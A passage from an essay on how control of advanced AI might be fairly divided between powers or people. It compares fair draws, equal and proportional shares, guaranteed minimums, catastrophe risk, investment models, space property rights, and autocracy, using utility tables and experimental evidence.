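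Bostrom and colleagues also observe that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want to reduce inequality rather than have a few poor people trade places with the rich. A fair draw between a strong country and a weak one offers only that kind of exchange. This explains why many egalitarians would find the draw disappointing, but it isn't a reason against preferring the draw to a fixed winner when nothing more equal is possible.

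Even when a more equal option is available, a lottery that is fair in expectation can lead to an unequal result. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (Igarashi and Oh, 2026) gives an example in which Tina fishes for tuna and Sam for salmon. Both known fishing grounds yield 5 tons of each fish. A third, unexplored ground has a 1 percent chance of holding 1,000 tons of tuna and, independently, a 1 percent chance of holding 1,000 tons of salmon. If it doesn't hold 1,000 tons of a fish, it holds none of that fish.

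If Tina gets both known grounds and Sam gets the unexplored one, each expects 10 tons, so neither envies the other beforehand. But one will end up envying the other unless the unexplored ground turns out to have salmon and no tuna, which has a probability of 0.0099. If each instead gets one known ground and Sam also gets the unexplored one, Tina will envy him at first, but there is a 99 percent chance that neither will envy the other in the end.

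The conflict arises because almost all of the expected value of the third, unexplored ground comes from a rare, enormous catch. Igarashi and Oh prove that the conflict disappears when catches follow the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counting random events. Sole control of AI is more like the unexplored ground. A small country that traded a guaranteed share for a tiny chance of controlling everything might get a fair deal in expectation, but it would almost certainly end up with nothing.

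### How people share chances in experiments

Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010), in *'Give me a chance!'*, tested whether people will give a rival a chance at a prize that only one of them can win. Their 128 participants were mostly undergraduates in Amsterdam. Some of them divided ten tokens between themselves and a passive partner. Depending on the rules, each token was worth a tenth of a prize, a 10 percent chance of winning in the holder's own separate lottery, or a 10 percent chance in a shared lottery with exactly one winner.

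Someone who cares only about outcomes, and would rather win than lose, should keep every token in the shared lottery. Someone who cares only about prospects should give away as many tokens in the shared lottery as in separate ones. Krawczyk and Le Lec focused on the 35 people who had given away at least one token when tokens stood for money. With prizes of €20 for each side, this group gave away an average of 2.43 tokens when they stood for money, 1.98 in separate lotteries and 1.34 in the shared one. Neither pattern fits these averages. In the group, 32 percent behaved as if only prospects mattered and 15 percent as if only outcomes did. Another 25 percent fitted both patterns, and 28 percent fitted neither.

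Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2013), in *Dictating the Risk*, ran a similar experiment at the University of Maryland, in which 76 students each divided 100 tokens between themselves and a partner. The students gave away an average of 21 tokens when each token was worth ten cents and 18 when each was a 1 percent chance in a shared lottery for $10. They could have guaranteed themselves the lottery prize, but 43 percent gave their partner some chance and 16 percent chose exactly even odds. The partners expected less generosity, and 58 percent predicted they would get no chance.

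Brock and colleagues conclude that people care about both prospects and outcomes. In a comment on the paper, Krawczyk and Le Lec (2016) say this is probably true but find the paper's evidence weak. The difference between 21 and 18 tokens isn't statistically significant. Students did give less when only the partner faced a risk, but they may have assumed that the partner would value a gamble below its average payoff. They could also hide a selfish choice behind the partner's bad luck, since the partner saw only the final payment. In the Amsterdam experiment, by contrast, the partner learned what the other person had decided.

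The experiments show that a sizeable minority will give up part of their own chance so that someone else has one. They are much weaker evidence about control over AI, where the winner might rule the loser permanently. A student who lost the lottery still received a participation fee and was no worse off afterwards. The students were also parties to the gamble, so their choices measure how much of their own chance they would give up for fairness, not how an impartial evaluator should rank the options. About half of those dividing the tokens in Amsterdam behaved completely selfishly, which suggests that a leader in the AI race might not offer its rival a draw.

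The party in the worse position may be more eager to gamble. Grimm, Kocher and colleagues (2020), in *Sharing or gambling?*, had participants choose between sharing a sum of money and a random draw that gave all of it to one side. Participants in the worse position took more risk than in an otherwise identical gamble that involved nobody else. A country offered the smaller share in a treaty might therefore hold out for a draw, even if its other choices suggest that it would accept the share.

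## What the rankings imply for allocation rules

Policies on advanced AI rarely specify a lottery directly. They set a rule for dividing control, and the resulting lottery depends on how strong the parties are at the start. Suppose A has 80 percent of present power and B has 20 percent, and each party's chance of winning a race equals its present share. Five rules would then work as follows:

- Equal shares give each party half.
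- Proportional shares give A 80 percent and B 20 percent for certain.
- Winner takes all leaves everything to the race, which A wins with probability 0.8.
- Winner takes all with a minimum keeps the same race but guarantees the loser 10 percent.
- A fair draw gives each party an even chance of sole control.

The next table assumes that both parties have the square-root curve, so half of control is worth 0.71 to each. The criteria with an inequality-aversion function apply a second square root to the utilities.

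| | Equal shares | Proportional shares | Winner takes all | Winner takes all, 10% minimum | Fair draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's expected utility | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| B's expected utility | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Utilitarian average | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Ex ante egalitarian | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Ex post sum, per head | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
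| Fleurbaey's criterion | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Ex ante maximin | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Ex post maximin | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |

Equal shares come first under all six criteria, and winner takes all comes last or ties for last. Linear utility produces more ties but reverses neither result. When two parties have the same concave utility curve and the total is fixed, equal division maximizes both total utility and the utility of the worse-off party in every state. An evaluator could rank equal division below another rule only by valuing inequality for its own sake or by rejecting one of those assumptions. For example, if utility rises faster than the share, both parties may prefer the draw.

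The ex ante Pareto principle gives equal shares less support, because A expects 0.80 from the race and only 0.71 from an equal division. But both parties prefer proportional shares to the race with a minimum, and prefer that race to winner takes all. Two powers that considered only their own prospects could therefore agree to keep their present shares. Moving from there to equal shares would lower A's expected utility by about 0.19 and raise B's by 0.26, so justifying the move requires comparing the two parties' utilities.

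Whether the fair draw ranks above proportional shares depends on the criterion. In the table, only ex ante maximin ranks the draw higher. With linear utility, ex ante egalitarianism also ranks the draw higher, by 0.50 to 0.45, and the utilitarian average is the same for both. Fleurbaey's criterion, also with linear utility, ranks proportional shares higher, by 0.45 to 0.25. An evaluator concerned with prospects would prefer the fair draw to shares that preserve A's lead, while one concerned with outcomes would accept that lead to avoid leaving somebody with nothing.

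### What a guaranteed minimum achieves

Now suppose the parties have equal odds, so winner takes all is worth 0.5 to each. If they guarantee the loser 10 percent, the winner's utility falls only from 1 to √0.9, or 0.95, while the loser's rises from 0 to √0.1, or 0.32. Each party's expected utility becomes

½ × 0.95 + ½ × 0.32 = 0.63.

Equal shares would raise it to 0.71. The minimum therefore provides 0.13 of a possible gain of 0.21, or about 64 percent. The next table gives the corresponding percentages for other minimums and for two of the egalitarian criteria.

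| Loser's minimum | Each party's expected utility | Gain in expected utility | Gain under Fleurbaey's criterion | Gain under ex post maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.55 | 23% | 40% | 14% |
| 5% | 0.60 | 48% | 62% | 32% |
| 10% | 0.63 | 64% | 74% | 45% |
| 20% | 0.67 | 82% | 88% | 63% |

These figures depend on the shape of the utility curve. In Forethought's model of a deal between great powers, where utility is logarithmic, a 10 percent minimum provides 87 percent of the gain from equality. With linear utility, the same minimum leaves each party's expected utility at 0.5, because each party gives up as winner what it gains as loser. The value under Fleurbaey's criterion still improves, from 0.25 to 0.40.

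They also depend on there being only two parties. Suppose one of 8 billion people wins control of everything and divides a tenth of it equally among the rest. With square-root utility, each person's expected utility is about 32 percent of what equal shares would provide. The winner would have to give up 41 percent of the total to raise this to 64 percent. A small reserve can achieve much more in a large population if people's wants are easier to satisfy than square-root utility implies.

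A party that is likely to win may accept a guaranteed minimum for the loser even if it would refuse equal shares. With square-root utility, a party refuses equal shares if its chance of winning is above 71 percent, but it accepts a 10 percent minimum at chances up to 86 percent and a 1 percent minimum at chances up to 95 percent. The guarantee still has to bind the winner after victory, when the winner no longer has any selfish reason to honour it. If the parties are dividing power, a tenth of the votes may be worth nothing unless it comes with rights that the majority cannot remove.

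### When sharing adds a risk of catastrophe

The comparison so far assumes that every rule is equally safe. Bostrom and colleagues warn that divided control could be dangerous because advanced AI might help someone discover a cheap way to destroy humanity, and rival powers might fail to agree on how to suppress it. They suggest that if no other safeguard would work, it could be better for one actor to have a decisive strategic advantage and use it to stabilise the world.

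Let *c* be the probability of catastrophe that equal sharing adds, and suppose for now that catastrophe is worth 0 to each party, the same as losing. With square-root utility and equal odds, sharing is worth 0.71 × (1 − *c*) and the draw is worth 0.5, so both parties prefer sharing while *c* is below about 29 percent. With linear utility, sharing is worth 0.5 × (1 − *c*), so any added risk makes both parties prefer the draw, and the Pareto principle ranks the draw higher. With the same linear utility, Fleurbaey's criterion with a square-root function gives the draw a value of 0.25, so it ranks sharing higher until *c* reaches 50 percent.

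The gap between 0 and 50 percent comes entirely from the evaluator's dislike of an unequal outcome. An evaluator who applies that criterion to two parties with linear utility could accept a 49 percent chance that both die, against the wishes of both, to avoid the certainty that one of them will dominate the other.

Such a high threshold is plausible only if losing really is as bad as catastrophe. Suppose catastrophe is worth −*k*, while losing is still worth 0. If *s* is the utility of an equal share and *d* is the value of the draw, sharing is better when

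*c* < (*s* − *d*) / (*s* + *k*).

| Value of catastrophe | Parties with square-root utility | Parties with linear utility | Evaluator who values the draw at 0.25, linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, the same as losing | 29% | 0% | 50% |
| −1 | 12% | 0% | 17% |
| −10 | 1.9% | 0% | 2.4% |

A value of −1 means that the gap between losing and catastrophe is as large as the gap between winning and losing. At −10, even a strong egalitarian should reject sharing that adds a 3 percent risk of catastrophe. Some people may instead prefer extinction to life under their rival. If they valued catastrophe at 0.2, the square-root threshold would rise to 41 percent.

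The last column keeps the value of the draw fixed at 0.25, but the square root of a negative utility is undefined, so an evaluator who used that function would have to measure all utilities from a lower zero. With catastrophe at 0, losing at 1 and winning at 2, the draw's equally distributed equivalent is 1.457, compared with 1.5 for sharing. The threshold then falls from 17 percent to 2.9 percent, because the winner and the loser are not very unequal when both are compared with death. Keeping the threshold at 17 percent would require a function that curves much more sharply.

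A guaranteed minimum may be the better compromise when full sharing is risky. With square-root utility, catastrophe again worth 0, and a 10 percent minimum that adds no risk, both parties prefer the minimum to equal shares once sharing adds a catastrophe risk of more than about 11 percent. The relevant risk is always the difference between the options, so if a race causes more accidents than a shared project would, *c* is negative and the risk strengthens the case for sharing.

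People outside both parties may have little stake in who wins but a large stake in whether anyone survives. If their lives would go equally well under either power or under both, any positive *c* makes them worse off. Two powers that consider only their own shares would therefore accept more risk than an evaluator who counted everyone.

### Three aims for policy

Bostrom and colleagues ask how the special circumstances of superintelligence should change the priorities that people with many different values already have. They don't try to choose one criterion. For allocating wealth and power, they arrive at three aims: universal benefit, a small guaranteed share for many values, and continuity.

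Universal benefit means that everyone who is alive at the transition or could be harmed by it gets some of the gains. This share compensates them for the risk. Nobody can compensate people killed in a catastrophe, so the compensation has to come in outcomes where things go well. Bostrom and colleagues generalise this to other activities that impose risk on bystanders. They add that such a rule shouldn't discourage useful experiments, since innovators would take too few risks if they had to pay for every risk they imposed on others but could not charge for the benefits.

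Suppose a person's life without the transition has utility 0.4, and the transition brings a 10 percent chance of death, which has utility 0. To be compensated for that risk, the person needs a utility of at least 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, if the transition succeeds. Someone whose life is now at 0.8 needs about 0.89. Full compensation for risk therefore leaves the better-off person further ahead, because that person had more to lose. This compensation satisfies the ex ante Pareto principle in comparison with no transition, but an egalitarian would also want the poor to gain more than the minimum.

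The guaranteed share for many values, which Bostrom and colleagues call "epsilon-magnanimity", applies to aims that a tiny fraction of total resources could satisfy and that few people oppose for reasons other than cost. One such aim is a basic income. They calculate that 5 percent of world output could pay everyone $40,000 a year if the economy were 50 to 75 times its size when they wrote, which would take about six doublings. Another aim is preventing cruelty to animals. A planner who cares about animals only slightly, rather than not at all, may allow factory farming in a poor world to keep meat cheap but would pay to end it in a rich enough one.

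In such a world, the chance that the share is zero matters more than its average size. Suppose a tenth of a percent is enough to meet everyone's basic needs, and one ruler is certain to give that amount. Another has a 10 percent chance of giving 10 percent and otherwise gives nothing. The second ruler gives ten times as much on average but leaves a 90 percent chance of widespread poverty. Every criterion in the table above therefore favours the smaller, certain gift, provided the recipients' utility levels off.

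Bostrom and colleagues give three reasons for the guarantee. Many people alive today would prefer a future that included it. Someone unsure which moral views are correct can give each of them a little and lose almost nothing. And people who want to be generous, or at least not to be mean, have a reason to make a special effort to secure it. They also describe two ways to secure it: many actors with different values could each keep some influence, or one very powerful actor could itself be slightly generous. Only the first protects against a bad winner, because the second depends on the winner being generous.

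Continuity means keeping enough order for agreements made now to remain in force, and avoiding unnecessary concentration and reshuffling of wealth and power. It is valuable partly because nobody will buy insurance against losing the race if contracts won't be honored afterward. People who expect to lose from a reshuffling also have a selfish reason to want continuity. Of the five rules, proportional shares preserve present positions the most. A fair draw preserves them the least, because it gives everything to one party, which is as likely to be the weaker one as the stronger.

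Continuity therefore conflicts with equal shares wherever power is unequal today. The other two aims don't settle the conflict, because proportional shares with a generous minimum can satisfy both. Someone defending full equality has to rely on an egalitarian criterion or on diminishing utility.

### Open global investment

In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an open global investment model, in which companies would develop advanced AI under government regulation and people all over the world could buy shares in them. If enough people did, the shareholders' votes would very roughly resemble a global democracy, and neither one government nor a few founders would own the AI.

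Widespread shareholding can divide the gains from a race that only one laboratory wins. Suppose A owns a laboratory with an 80 percent chance of winning everything, and B owns its only rival. If A trades a fifth of its laboratory for four fifths of B's, A gets 80 percent and B gets 20 percent whichever laboratory wins. With square-root utility, A's expected utility rises from 0.80 to 0.89 and B's from 0.20 to 0.45. The exchange replaces winner takes all with proportional shares, so the Pareto principle and all six criteria support it.

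Several things could prevent such exchanges. Bostrom and colleagues observe that outsiders often cannot buy into private companies or start-ups that work in secret, and that countries may depend on one industry with no way to hedge. Technology can also change so fast that investors notice the winning firm only after its share price has risen. Some people will bet heavily on one firm anyway, and a few of them will end up richer than everyone who diversified.

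Opening a company to all investors also doesn't help people who have nothing to invest. Trammell and Ho (2026) warn in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that people with little savings could lose their jobs to AI and have no other way to support themselves. Under ex post maximin, a plan that leaves even one such person with nothing scores no better than winner takes all. Giving every adult a small block of shares would solve this, and would turn the model into proportional shares with a minimum.

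Profits are also easier to divide than control. An investor with 20 percent of the shares gets 20 percent of the profits but may lose every vote. The utilities in the example therefore apply to B's wealth, and B's share of power could be worth much less. A government that regulates the company might seize it once the technology became decisive.

### Property rights in space

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends a scenario in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly and delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that AI systems take over most office jobs in the scenario and governments respond with a "citizen's dividend", which starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. Such a dividend meets the aim of universal benefit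 for everyone it covers and would raise almost anybody's lowest possible outcome far above zero.

The more contested part is in an epilogue, where people receive tradable claims to resources in space. One reader of *AI 2040* estimated in a comment that the expected value of each person's claim is about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. The claims start out equal, but people who care little about distant galaxies could sell theirs for things they want on Earth, so the wealthiest buyers might end up owning most of the universe.

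Critics object that such a system would keep whoever happened to be rich in the decade when advanced AI arrived far ahead for as long as anybody lives. Because long life may eventually depend on energy and computing power, a person with a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as a person with one. Even a very rich underclass would then die much earlier than the people who owned more.

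The strength of the objection depends on the utility curve. If a single galaxy gives someone nearly everything they could want, both owners have a utility close to 1, and the objection is weak even under ex post maximin. If utility grows in proportion to the length of life, their utilities differ enormously. The utilitarian average is still the same however a fixed number of galaxies is divided, so the objection also requires a concern for inequality. Under both assumptions, Fleurbaey's criterion strongly supports the objection.

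The reader who valued the claims doubted that most people would sell, because the claims would be worth so much that there might not be enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of them. That would be true if sellers asked for anything near what galaxies could eventually yield. But people who place no value on a distant galaxy may accept very little, as most Russians did when they sold their privatisation vouchers.

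One remedy is to ban sales of the claims, just as many countries ban the sale of organs. But a ban also blocks trades that would benefit both sides, so the ex ante Pareto principle counts against it unless sellers don't understand what they are giving up. Another remedy is to hand out the resources in stages, perhaps a tenth now, a tenth in a century and a tenth in a thousand years. If A received 80 percent of the first tenth and the parties divided everything else equally, A would end with 53 percent and B with 47. This works only if the owners of the first tenth don't become strong enough to dictate how to divide the rest.

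Taxes could also undo an unequal start. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests that voters facing immortal, unemployed plutocrats might be willing to tax wealth until it grew more slowly than the economy. A fortune that grew one percentage point a year more slowly than the economy would see its share of the total halve about every 70 years. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends democracy in the far future partly because democratic institutions can commit to peaceful redistribution and correct their errors. Inequality is therefore permanent only if the property rules also protect owners from future voters.

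Enforcing any rules across galaxies might require that kind of permanence. A supplement to *AI 2040* suggests that every probe sent to another star could carry a superintelligent guard to stop settlers from seizing resources that belong to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea. News of a violation could take millions of years to reach another galaxy, so punishment would come too late. The guards would keep a decisive strategic advantage in every colony, enforce a short universal code, and perhaps collect taxes.

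Forethought acknowledges that this would lock in whatever code the guards enforced, though legitimate authorities could send updates. Making the code hard to change would help protect it from rogue actors but may also block moral progress. The essay supports the system only with very strong guarantees that the guards would enforce nothing beyond the code. The system is also a single point of failure, because a flaw shared by all the guards could leave one ruler in control of a universe with billions of owners.

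*On Owning Galaxies* argues that it is a failure of imagination to suppose that shares in an AI company will one day be exchangeable for moons and galaxies. If property rights don't survive, claims will be worthless however equally they were distributed, and what matters is who holds power when those rights collapse.

### Sharing power to fund shared moral goals

Sharing control can benefit even people who would rather buy simulations of themselves, as long as they jointly fund something they all value. Forethought also gives a version of this argument with entirely linear utility. A million people each own a galaxy and value simulations a thousand times as much as the common good. Acting alone, each fills their own galaxy with simulations and gets a value of 1.

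If they all agree to fund the common good instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, for a value of 1,000. A draw for sole control would be worth 1 to each of them. They would therefore prefer sharing even if it added a 99 percent risk of a catastrophe no worse than losing the draw.

The argument depends on how many parties share power. If *N* people value private goods *R* times as much as common ones, the agreement multiplies value by *N*/*R*. Two great powers gain nothing from it if each values its own projects more than twice as much as shared ones. The argument therefore supports distributing power among thousands or millions of people, which a treaty dividing control between two governments doesn't do.

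The agreement also needs a way to make everyone contribute. Some owners might even alter their own minds to stop valuing the common good, so that they could refuse to pay for it. Forethought is most optimistic about distributing power broadly under a government that can tax people to fund goals they vote for. It warns against a world of millions of independent territories, where nobody could require anyone to pay.

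Other preferences weaken the argument. Many people today seem to give a fixed fraction of their income to charity however much good it does. If that continues, neither agreements nor wider ownership would change how much they spend on shared goals. If people want only a limited amount for themselves, wider ownership can even reduce that spending. Suppose there are 100 units of resources and ten people, each of whom wants at most 10 units for private use. A sole owner would keep 10 and might spend the other 90 on shared goals. Ten equal owners would each keep all 10 of their units, provided each values a unit spent on shared goals less than a tenth as much as a unit for private use.

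Even then, equal shares give people better prospects than a draw. Suppose a unit of the common good is worth 0.05 to everyone. With equal shares, each person gets a value of 10. Under the draw, each expects 1 from private use and 4.5 from the common good, or 5.5 in total. More spending on shared goals is therefore not always better for the people who share them. An evaluator who favoured sole control because it increases that spending would have to give the goals more importance than the parties themselves do.

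A lone ruler might also fund common goals because they treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will choose elsewhere in a very large universe, as some decision theorists think people should. Such a ruler might expect that by funding something widely valued, they would learn that countless others were doing so too. Spending on the common good would then depend much less on how widely people on Earth share power. But the ruler would have to accept a disputed theory, whereas taxation works even if taxpayers don't know about the theory.

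The outcome also depends on what people choose to fund. They could agree on something worthless or cruel, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. They might also prefer to coordinate within narrower groups. Forethought calculates that someone who values national projects a hundred times as much as universal ones would rather coordinate with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people worldwide. Wide power-sharing improves the prospects of those who share power, but anyone outside the coalition benefits only if its members care about them.

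### Future people and autocrats

An equal division among everyone alive at the transition gives nothing directly to anyone born later. Suppose there are two living people and two future people, all with linear utility. If the living take half each and leave no inheritance, Fleurbaey's criterion scores the result at 0.125. If each of the four gets a quarter, the score is 0.25. The utilitarian average is 0.25 in both cases. Egalitarian criteria can therefore treat an equal division among the living as seriously unequal when future people are counted.

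Reserving a full share for every future person creates another problem, because people could increase their family's holdings by having more children. One person could create a million copies of a digital mind overnight. Bostrom and colleagues point out that democracies would face the same problem with votes. Democracies could deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let the rich buy influence by paying for copies that vote as they do.

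One suggestion is to make voting rights hereditary. A voter who creates a new person splits their vote with that person, so the family's total stays the same. This removes the incentive to multiply, but after enough generations, someone from a large family might have a thousandth of a vote while someone from a small family still has a whole one. The rule entrenches today's families more than an equal division of property does. Another suggestion is that anyone who wants to create a new mind should first set aside enough to give it a good life. That guarantees future people a minimum without giving anyone a reason to create more of them.

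The objection is strongest against a permanent division of everything, and weaker if the living take only part of the resources and leave later generations to allocate the rest. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* favours keeping options open in this way, by delaying decisions about space and making new global institutions explicitly temporary. The drawback, as with a time-limited deal between great powers, is that the parties race to be stronger when the agreement expires.

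Giving shares to states can also leave some citizens with nothing. If B is an autocracy, an equal treaty gives half of control to its ruler, who may share none of the benefits. Suppose B's citizens would get a good life, worth 1, if the democratic power A won an even contest, and nothing if B won or the treaty were signed. The contest is then worth 0.5 to each of them, and the treaty is worth 0. Both governments may prefer the treaty, but it no longer improves everyone's prospects once B's citizens are counted separately from their government.

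AI could also make the ruler's position much safer. Autocrats have depended on soldiers, officials and police who might refuse their orders. Bostrom and colleagues warn that automated surveillance and security could let a regime do without their support and keep more of the country's wealth. In the future that *Introducing Plan A* describes, aligned AI systems eventually hold the nuclear weapons and would stop anyone who tried to use them in a coup, while China's paramount leader keeps control of everyday policy. Unless such a system also allowed peaceful changes of government, it could protect an autocrat from his own people as reliably as it protects everyone from war. If the ruler's share included distant galaxies, he might eventually rule far more people than have ever lived on Earth.

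Defenders of such treaties can reply that the realistic alternative is a fight for everything, which the autocrat might win. One commenter on *AI 2040* compares the arrangement to the religious toleration that ended many wars between sides that found each other's beliefs intolerable. The scenario bans slavery and torture everywhere, and the commenter suggests adding a right to leave. Another replies that such bans fall far short of what people need, and asks what would stop believers from using AI to keep themselves, and perhaps others, faithful to one doctrine forever.

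Guaranteeing a minimum directly to each person would address the problem better than giving the state a larger share. In the example, B's citizens would prefer the treaty to the contest if the treaty guaranteed each of them a life worth more than 0.5. It could do this through an income paid to individuals, a right to emigrate with their share, and outside inspectors to verify both. The ruler might refuse these terms because they would weaken his hold on the country. Negotiators would then have to decide how much protection for B's citizens they could give up to avoid a contest that might leave the whole world under the same ruler.
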